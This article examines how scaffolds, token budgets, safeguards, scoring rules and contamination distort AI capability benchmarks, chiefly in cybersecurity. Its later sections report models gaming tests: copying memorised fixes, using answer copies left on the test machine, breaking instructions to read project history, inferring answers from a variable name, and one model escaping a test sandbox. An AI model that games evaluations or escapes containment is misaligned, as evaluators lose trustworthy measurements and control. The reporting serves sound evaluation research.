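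Researchers have compared more scaffolds in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses a public SWE-bench leaderboard. For models listed with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold is 15.6 percentage points, which is larger than the median gap of 12.0 points between the best and worst model in the same scaffold.

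Those medians don't prove that the scaffold matters more than the model. The widest gap, nearly 30 points, is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appears in nine scaffolds and so had more chances to score very high or very low. Repeat entries of the same model in the same scaffold also differ by a median of 5.4 points. When *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates both effects together on a connected set of entries, the model effects span 48 points and the scaffold effects 38.

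*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, none of them in security. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark did better than a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The paper also cites a ninefold difference in cost between two web-browsing agents with nearly equal accuracy as evidence of how much scaffolds matter. But those agents ran different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the scaffold may explain only part of the difference.

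The best scaffold for one model may not be the best for another. On the web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in the other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where values near 1 mean close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark, although the second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

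A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 CORE-Bench tasks in each of two scaffolds, but it solved 12 of the tasks in only one scaffold. Across both, it solved 38 of the 39. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two runs in the same scaffold, because agents don't succeed consistently.

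METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is the main evidence that polished scaffolds may add little. The developers' own products did not do much better than the two fairly general scaffolds METR normally uses, although critics had suspected they would. METR re-sampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in 14.5%.

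One reason may be that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user to respond. Another reason may be that stronger models benefit less from scaffolds. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and AISI found that the benefit of elaborate scaffolds for software tasks peaked in late 2024.

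### Prompts and machines

Prompt wording alone usually matters less. Epoch AI tested one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, while varying the prompt and a setting that controls randomness. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was no more than the variation between runs with identical settings.

Prompts can have a larger effect on agents. *CTFusion* (2026) tested two older models on a set of CTF tasks with and without an instruction to rely on their own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the task. Their combined success rate was 13.6% (49 successes) without the instruction and 9.7% (35 successes) with it. The instruction was meant to stop the models from recalling published solutions, but it may also have discouraged them from using legitimate knowledge. Chance could also explain the difference. In contrast, Anthropic's reminder to continue helped Mythos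 5.1 on ExploitBench.

The computers that run the test can affect scores too. Anthropic found that up to 6% of tasks in its runs of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

### Safeguards

Safeguards can change a security score more than any other part of the setup. When Kassianik and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, it refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%, although Mythos Preview had solved the whole benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and solved the other 11, scoring 9.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling model, refused 39 attempts and failed only one of the rest. The scaffold ended each attempt at the first refusal, which maximised the effect of refusals on the scores.

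GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account. Verification probably explains most of this increase, but something else may also have changed. All three GPT-5.6 models that Kassianik and colleagues tested scored 12 to 14 points lower on the defensive tasks after verification, and there is no obvious reason why verification would make a model worse at searching logs.

Refusals had little effect on older scores. *PentestEval* (2025) counted 6 refusals in 648 runs that asked models to write or revise exploits, and reran them. If public models from 2026 refuse more often, comparing them with those from 2025 could show a steep fall in security skill when only the safeguards had changed. Safeguards may matter less for open-weight models. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) compared DeepSeek and GLM models with versions altered to remove refusals, and the altered versions had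 no consistent advantage.

### Converting a better setup into training compute

Percentage-point gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, suppose a benchmark score rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and a new scaffold adds 14 points. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(14/20), or about 5.

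Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of published techniques: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. They cost little to develop, and the extra training some required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates come from previously published results rather than new experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work.

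*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) later used the same unit to estimate yearly progress. It puts the combined effect of better training methods and more hardware at more than a 10-fold increase in computation each year, and at more than 30-fold when improvements made after the main training are included. Those later improvements would contribute a factor of about three a year.

Later measurements cast doubt on any single factor. Newer models gain more from a large token budget but seem to gain less from an elaborate scaffold. How much a technique helped in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a model released in 2026.

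### Cost per success

A very large budget will reveal more of what a model can do, but it may be too expensive to be realistic. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Failed attempts can make up most of that total. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an exploit that GPT-5.2 produced in one run for about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150.

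As the budget rises, cost per success tends to fall and then rise again, in a U shape. Consider 100 attempts at a hard task:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 | $200 | $50 |
| $10 | 40 | $840 | $21 |
| $50 | 50 | $2,990 | $60 |

These numbers are invented, but AISI and Irregular both found the same pattern on their difficult tasks. Nearly every attempt ends before it can succeed if the limit is low, but if it is very high, most of the money goes to attempts that went wrong long before they ended.

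Data from Kassianik and colleagues show the rising side of the curve. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt at Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash would have had 89 successes for $30.43, or $0.34 each. With a limit of $2.10 it had 101 successes for $48.88, or $0.48 each. The 12 additional successes cost about $1.54 apiece. (The published costs per solve are three times as high, because they divide the cost of three rounds of attempts by the average number of tasks solved in one round.)

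AISI suggests choosing the budget at the bottom of the curve. That is sensible for a security team that wants value for money, but it can understate risk. In the invented example, a $10 budget gives the lowest cost per success, but the model solves the task more often with $50. An attacker who expects to steal a million dollars won't mind paying $60 per success instead of $21.

Testing is affordable by comparison. Attempts with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

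### Does a larger budget help as much with software?

McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones on five benchmarks outside security. The budget increases varied greatly in size, so the last column divides each gain in score by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Benchmark | Budget increase (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
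|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | under 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that budgets above the usual ones would raise scores only a little on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but on Terminal-Bench the budget rose by less than half a doubling, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The gain per doubling on Terminal-Bench is close to that on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath average rests on only 12 problems.

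Letting a model reason more before it acts doesn't always raise its score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting brought no improvement in 21 of 36 cases.

METR found a similar limit when it tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on its own tasks, which are mostly software work. It raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed. If the horizon had responded as strongly as GPT-5.3-Codex's did in the Lyptus study, it would have grown almost threefold. METR's test started from a larger budget, so the model may already have made the gains that come easily from extra tokens. Another possible reason is that a missing flag makes it clear that a CTF is unsolved, while a faulty program can look finished, so the agent stops with tokens left.

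## How can a better model be told apart from a better setup?

When a developer releases a new model, the scaffold, prompts and budget have often changed too. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers often report gains from scaffolds but rarely measure how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

To tell a better model from a better setup, evaluators hold some parts of the test fixed and vary others. They have published several designs for this.

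### One setup for old and new models

AISI's time-horizon series uses the simplest design, giving every model the same basic scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. If a newer model does better, the improvement therefore comes from the model or from chance.

AISI acknowledges that the token cap makes the scores too low. GPT-5.5, for example, solved one of the six longest tasks reliably only without the cap. The cap can also distort comparisons between models. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap hides more of their ability and can make progress look slower than it is.

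*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports software task scores for two models run in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8%, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 76.8%.

Keeping a scaffold identical across models can be difficult. METR used one scaffold for most models in its original time-horizon series, but Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR changed it slightly for o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

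The tester also has to choose which scaffold to hold fixed, and that choice can decide which model wins. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks of computer work, and also tested Claude and GPT in their developers' own products. The table shows how many of 63 tasks Claude and GPT solved on Terminal-Bench 4, a newer version of the command-line test.

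| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| Developer's own product | 31 | 35 |

Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be due to chance. But the gap between the models shifts by 24 tasks from OpenHands to PI, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

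Small design choices can have large effects. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs in PI ended with the agent stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. It stopped 55 runs for this reason, 48 of them with Kimi K3.

### Old models in the new setup

If the scaffold has improved since the old model was tested, the tester can rerun the old model in the new scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes such a case. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested models on CORE-Bench Hard in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran four Claude models in Claude Code. The table combines the post's figures with those on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

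| Model | Released | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code. Without the re-runs, a reader couldn't tell whether Claude Code would also have raised Opus 4.1's score. In the re-runs, Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.5 solved 16 more. Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so the four-task drop could be chance, but the 16-task rise is much too large for that. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1, so a tester who had kept the old scaffold would have missed the improvement.

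Grading has to stay the same too. The team later corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task, which raised Opus 4.5's score to about 95%. The leaderboard has a corrected score only for that run, so the 95% can't be compared with the older models' scores.

Re-testing old models can also change a trend. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-tested older models with new tasks and new testing software. Their time horizons came out lower, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Because METR changed both the tasks and the software at once, the result does not show how much each one mattered.

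### Each model at its best

A buyer or an attacker can choose a scaffold that suits the model, so the relevant comparison for them is between models in their best known setups. METR came close to this comparison when it ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step. Preliminary measurements suggest that each model did better in the scaffold METR used for it than in the other.

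In Li and colleagues' results, the difference between the two leading models on Terminal-Bench 4 almost disappears when each uses its best scaffold. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. The best scaffold need not be the most expensive. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved five fewer tasks.

This design favours models that testers have tried in many scaffolds over newly released ones, because the best known setup depends on how hard people have looked for it. Epoch AI's security index has a mild version of this bias. For each ExploitBench task, it uses the better of a model's results with and without reminders to continue, which favours models tested both ways.

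Technical faults can also make a good setup look bad. When METR tested the developers' products, its scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading transcripts of tasks on which the products had done surprisingly badly. It then rescored those runs.

### Curves instead of single scores

McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) at every token budget up to a high limit, using the same scaffold and prompts. They let each attempt run until it succeeded or reached a stopping point, and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within that budget. If the newer model scores higher at every budget, it is the better model in that setup, but if the two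 models' score curves cross, which one is better depends on the budget.

In the same data, newer models improved more by solving new tasks, and solving them reliably, than by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included the security CTFs. They solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five benchmarks, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four.

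A curve also shows whether the tester stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the score must rise by less than 0.3 points over that doubling. On 100 tasks with five attempts each, 0.3 points is only one or two successes, so a curve can easily meet or miss this threshold by chance.

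When small-budget scores are read off a long run, the resulting curve may differ from what separate tests at each budget would show. An agent that knows it has little budget left may hurry to submit something, as METR points out, while an agent with plenty left will keep working. The curve also describes only one scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that a shared framework can still fail to bring out everything a model can do.

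### Open-weight models as fixed references

A developer can replace a closed model with a newer checkpoint under the same name, as happened with Mythos Preview. Downloaded weights stay the same, so if a tester changes the scaffold and re-runs a downloaded model, any rise in its score must come from the new setup or chance.

The reference model has to be good enough to benefit from a better setup. On the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 8.9% in a general-purpose scaffold and 11.1% in the scaffold built for the benchmark, a difference of one task. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks when it was switched to Claude Code, so a tester who relied on GPT-OSS-120B might wrongly conclude that scaffolds hardly matter on CORE-Bench.

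The tester also has to control which weights are running. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, through its developer's online service. With one scaffold, the service sent the images in four tasks to a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Running the downloaded weights directly would have prevented this.

Researchers can also use open-weight models to check whether an impressive result required a new model. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a startup, that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is a useful control, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

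### Splitting one gain between model and budget

Even with good data, the model's estimated contribution can depend on how it is calculated. For example, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, GPT-4o (released in 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A 59% gain would bring Opus 4.6 to 15.6 steps, which agrees with the rounded average of 16 that AISI published later.

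AISI ran GPT-4o with at most 10 million tokens. Epoch AI judged that the model had stopped improving far below that limit, so it would probably still have averaged about 1.7 steps with 100 million.

| | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | about 1.7 (assumed) |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 15.6 |

The total gain from the top left of the table to the bottom right is 13.9 steps. If the tester changes the model first and then the budget, they would attribute 9.8 − 1.7 = 8.1 steps to the model and 15.6 − 9.8 = 5.8 to the budget. If they change the budget first, they would attribute all 13.9 steps to the model, because GPT-4o gains nothing from the budget change.

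The disputed 5.8 steps appear only when the new model is combined with the large budget, an effect statisticians call an interaction. It arises because using a large budget well is an ability that Opus 4.6 has and GPT-4o largely lacks.

Averaging the two orders would credit 11.0 steps to the model and 2.9 to the budget. This average, known as the Shapley value, is a recognised convention for dividing a joint gain, but it adds no information about the models.

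The split also depends on the assumed score for GPT-4o. If a better scaffold had let it reach four steps with 100 million tokens, changing the budget first would credit 2.3 steps to the budget and 11.6 to the model. Measuring the gain in hours instead of steps could also change the proportions, because some steps take more work than others. AISI estimated that the first 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours it then allowed for the whole attack, which leaves 8 hours for the last ten steps.

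In other cases the order matters much less. On CORE-Bench, moving from Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent to Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code raised the score by 28.9 percentage points. The model accounts for 11.1 of those points if it changes first and 15.6 if it changes second, so the model and the scaffold both contributed substantially in either order.

### Can the two be separated at all?

In its tests of larger budgets, AISI could not precisely quantify how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* concludes that the two effects are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits the available solutions and the model determines how well they are used. For example, GPT-5.4 took answers from chart images in 56% of its runs in CORE-Agent but only 1% in Codex, where it more often worked from the program's output. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 51.3%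 in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex.

Training makes the boundary even less clear, since developers can train a model to work with a particular scaffold and its tools. The CORE-Bench team suspects that this is why Opus 4.5 did so well in Claude Code. The team also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

Li and colleagues cite a more direct test using Polar, a system that trains a model while it works inside an existing scaffold. The same model gained 0.6 points from training in Qwen Code, its own developer's scaffold, and 22.6 points from training in Codex. Only the weights changed, so anyone testing with a fixed setup would attribute all 22.6 points to a better model. But much of the gain may come from familiarity with Codex, which would help little in another scaffold.

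Still, a model trained with a scaffold does not always perform best in it. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, but Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them. METR also found no clear advantage for the developers' products.

It is also uncertain whether the problem will fade as models improve. The scores in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* suggest that it might. They span 20 points across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about 4 for Opus 4 and 4.5, although the paper covers fewer scaffolds for the newer models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before testing that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but found otherwise. On the harder questions in GAIA, a test of general assistant work, changing the scaffold moved a Claude Opus model's accuracy by as much as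 28 points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They divide the variation in scores into the average difference between models, the average difference between scaffolds, and the interaction, which is large when different scaffolds suit different models. They argue that the scaffold and interaction parts together outweigh the model part.

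Li and colleagues' grid of five models and four scaffolds allows a check. These are the shares of the variation on Terminal-Bench 4, calculated from the published scores:

| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| The three with the highest averages | 48% | 11% | 41% |

The claim is false across all five models and barely true among the best three. Even that narrow result is uncertain, because each pairing of model and setup has only one scored run per task and chance inflates the interaction. The pattern makes sense, since the choice of model matters less when the models are similar. A new model usually differs more from one released a year or two earlier than from a current rival, so the objection weakens leaderboards of current models more than measurements of long-term progress.

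A comparison in a fixed setup also shows how much the result improves if a user replaces the old model and changes nothing else. On The Last Ones, the improvement is 8.1 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and probably about 13.9 steps with a budget of 100 million.

We can establish that one model is better than another without dividing a gain between model and setup. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all four shared scaffolds on all three benchmarks, so its lead over them does not depend on which of those scaffolds is used. Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 is better does depend on the scaffold, so a claim that either is better should name the setup. Because the effects of model and setup can't be separated, no single figure can give the share of progress due to models, but claims that models have improved can still be well supported.

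### What testers need to disclose

Researchers have proposed several reporting standards. Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to either use the same scaffold for every model or vary scaffolds and models together and report how the two interact. Evaluators should also, they say, disclose how the scaffold selects the text a model sees, handles its tool calls and checks its output. AISI asks evaluators to report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that they do not yet do so consistently. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results across a range of budgets and comparing model generations at the same budget.

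Together with the problems described above, these proposals suggest a minimum for any comparison of models:

| Disclosure | What to state |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version tested, and whether it is the version customers get |
| Budget | Every limit on tokens, turns, time and money, and how often runs reached it |
| Attempts | The number per task, how they count towards the score, and whether the model could resubmit or learn that an answer was wrong |
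| Scaffold | Its name and version, the tools and prompts, and any changes made for one model |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, how refusals were scored, and whether another model answered blocked requests |

AISI's chart for The Last Ones follows much of this advice. Its caption lists the number of runs and the token limit for each model, and a dashed line marks the budget above which some averages use fewer runs. For example, Opus 4.5's average uses 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

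Disclosure also lets others avoid false comparisons. OpenAI changed its setup for CTF tasks between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI treats the results before and after the change as two separate benchmarks. Epoch AI could not check the setup as closely for a private web-exploit test by the security company XBOW, which published scores for six models but did not confirm further details.

Complete transcripts are even more useful, since they can show whether a run failed because the model made a poor decision or because a command never finished. Li and colleagues released all 6,204 scored runs. Full ExploitBench runs are also public for the other models in Epoch AI's index, but not for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners.

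## What can make a reported score misleading?

A developer can disclose its whole setup and still publish a misleading score. Some distortions come from reporting choices, such as how the developer counts attempts or which test results it publishes. A reader who knows about these choices can often correct for them. Faults in the tests are harder to correct for, because a model can pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it.

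### How developers count attempts

In May 2026, OpenAI counted successes differently on each of three security tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, a less capable sibling of GPT-5.5, according to the model's system card. On CVE-Bench, it reported pass@1 over three runs to see how consistent the model was. On its cyber ranges, it used pass@16. On CTF tasks, it made 16 runs and recorded "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one run).

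The CTF rule is ambiguous. The usual way to estimate pass@12 from 16 runs is to calculate what share of all possible selections of 12 runs contain a success. But if "best set" means the 12 runs with the best results, a single success in 16 runs earns full marks, so the score is pass@16.

| Successes in 16 runs | pass@1 | pass@12, usual estimate | pass@12, best 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 75% | 100% |
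| 2 | 13% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 19% | 99% | 100% |

Either version is too high if read as the chance of success on one attempt. Comparisons between OpenAI's own models are safer, as long as the rule stays the same.

Two companies can also report the same benchmark differently. For ExploitBench, Anthropic publishes both the average number of points per attempt, out of 16, and the share of points that a model earned at least once in three attempts.

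| Model | Average per attempt, as a share of 16 points | Earned at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 62% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 34% |

GPT-6 Astra's 100% on this benchmark means that it fully exploited every task at least once in five attempts, not that it succeeded every time. This is the more generous kind of scoring, and it pools five attempts instead of three. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also adjusted its metric and testing infrastructure since the previous model, which raised scores slightly.

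### Which tasks and tests they publish

OpenAI ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the benchmark to its own infrastructure. A model that scores 90% on those 34 could score anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5% on all 40, depending on how hard the other six are. Leaving them out can therefore inflate a strong model's score much more than it can lower it.

OpenAI changed its CTF setup between o3 and GPT-5, which could have raised or lowered scores. This mainly makes the trend harder to interpret, since nobody can tell from the published scores how much of any jump at that point came from the new model.

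Developers also decide when to drop a test. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its CTF tasks and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. That is reasonable, but it leaves readers without the scores they would need to compare GPT-6 Astra with models from 2025. OpenAI partly made up for this by also reporting results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the new tests.

Selective publication usually makes a model look better overall than it is, even if every score is accurate. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, points out that the security tests in Anthropic's launch chart mostly measured attack ability. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, tested whether the model could repair known flaws without breaking the software. Fable 5 ranked in the middle of the leaderboard, with 59.8% for working code and 19.0% for security. Anyone who took the launch chart as a measure of general security skill would have expected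 a better score, though this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

### Was Mythos Preview level with GPT-5.5?

In spring 2026, some people thought the published scores showed Mythos Preview about level with GPT-5.5, while others thought they showed it far ahead. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement, and both made Mythos Preview look weaker than the model that Anthropic's partners received.

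A reported score can be misleading when two checkpoints share a name, as happened with "Mythos Preview". Some testers had run the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. AISI tested both, so two people could cite different AISI results for "Mythos Preview".

Mix-ups like this are hard to avoid, because outside testers often have to start before the final model is ready. AISI's results for Mythos 5 also came from early checkpoints. An old model's score can also change. OpenAI warns that the scores its system cards give for earlier models, as a comparison, may come from versions newer than the ones it launched.

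The other reason was that Mythos Preview already scored near the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, so a weaker model could come close to it. Its lead became clear only on newer tests that left more room for higher scores, such as ExploitBench.

Some sceptics had reasons other than those scores. Soon after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic made out. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and that Anthropic had not made clear how much people had helped it find software flaws or under what conditions it found them. This was a fair criticism of the evidence at the time. AISI's tests and ExploitBench later answered part of it, although Anthropic ran the ExploitBench trials itself.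 But a benchmark cannot show how much people contributed to a search of real software.

James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues instead that Mythos mainly makes it cheaper to find and exploit flaws, and that the leading intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years. He expects the main beneficiaries to be criminals and smaller states that lacked the resources. Lewis offers no measurements to support the comparison with intelligence agencies, and such measurements would be hard to obtain. But his argument could hold even if Mythos has a large lead on benchmarks, because a model can be far better than every other model and still do nothing that a well-funded team could not.

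The best-known reply came from Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, and had been accused of alarmism over a video about the model. He gave even odds that people had overstated its abilities, then set out the case that they hadn't. He argued that the benchmarks on which the two models looked alike did not test the ability that had worried people, which was finding serious new flaws in important software. In a direct comparison on Firefox, Mythos Preview had built 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 had built two. Anthropic had also published cryptographic fingerprints of flaws it had not yet disclosed, so outsiders could later check whether it had found them.

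Wiblin added that if GPT-5.5 was just as good, that was more reason for concern, because the ability was spreading faster. This is a good argument about how governments should respond, but it does not support Anthropic's claim of a leap. He also withdrew his claim that Anthropic's model could "break into almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic had not released enough information to confirm it, and iPhones in particular are very hard to attack.

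The later benchmarks supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in exploit development. It is less clear whether the model was also a leap in bug discovery, because the main evidence is the number of bugs found in real software, which also depends on how much people spend on looking for them.

### Remembered answers

Most security benchmarks use old flaws whose fixes are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it inflates scores. In an ExploitBench example from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received the description and fix for one V8 flaw and failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw and used that one to take control. Knowledge of old flaws is useful against software that nobody has updated, but it is not evidence that a model can exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

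Contamination can also exaggerate progress, because newer models usually have more recent training data, which contains more of the answers. To check for this, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. Astra still took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Its lead over the older model is therefore real, even if contamination inflated its 100% score on the original test.

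Another remedy for contamination is to use private material. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, uses 19 programs written for the test. With four attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. The test is free of contamination, but a better model could score only slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra.

Compagna's audit shows how often a model can pass a task by recalling a published fix. Endor Labs confirmed cheating on 38 of its 200 tasks, and in 33 of those Fable 5 had reproduced the fix from memory. One 34-line solution matched the published fix character for character, including an idiosyncratic comment. Another cited the flaw's catalogue number, which appeared nowhere in the task or the code. Counting those 33 passes would add 16.5 percentage points to the model's score, so Endor Labs excludes them from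 its main scores.

Less obvious cases require judgement. In Endor Labs' tests, Fable 5 solved four tasks that no earlier model had solved. Two of its solutions were suspiciously close to the published repairs. Compagna leans towards thinking they were genuine, because they differed from the published repairs in small ways and the model's reasoning showed it working out the repair.

### Shortcuts and faulty graders

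A model can also find the answer during the test. In four of Endor Labs' cases, Fable 5 found a correct copy of the code elsewhere on the test machine. In another, it looked up the old code in the project's history, although the instructions forbade this. OpenAI found a similar leak in a biology test that asked models to pick the proteins that would bind to a target. The test concealed that only one of the five candidates was right, but some interim checkpoints inferred this from a variable name containing "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

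Some agents in 2026 cyber tests acted outside the test environment, which also makes the measurement unreliable. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records one model doing this.

Blocking the shortcuts that inflate scores can also make scores too low. OpenAI used a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software. This makes cheating harder, but it also takes away resources that a real attacker would have.

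A grader that rejects correct work makes scores too low. Some of Endor Labs' security checks are so closely tied to the original fix that a correct solution tends to fail them if it wasn't copied. The company leaves these tasks out of its main scores but keeps them to detect copying, since a model that passes one has probably copied the answer. Five of the 33 memorised solutions were on such tasks.

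OpenAI found a fault in the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find flaws in browser engines. The grader could not accurately trace a crash to the code that caused it, which limited how well any model could score. OpenAI added a second agent to examine each attempt and check whether repairing the code in question would stop the crash. The new scores are probably more accurate but are not comparable with those in the previous system card.

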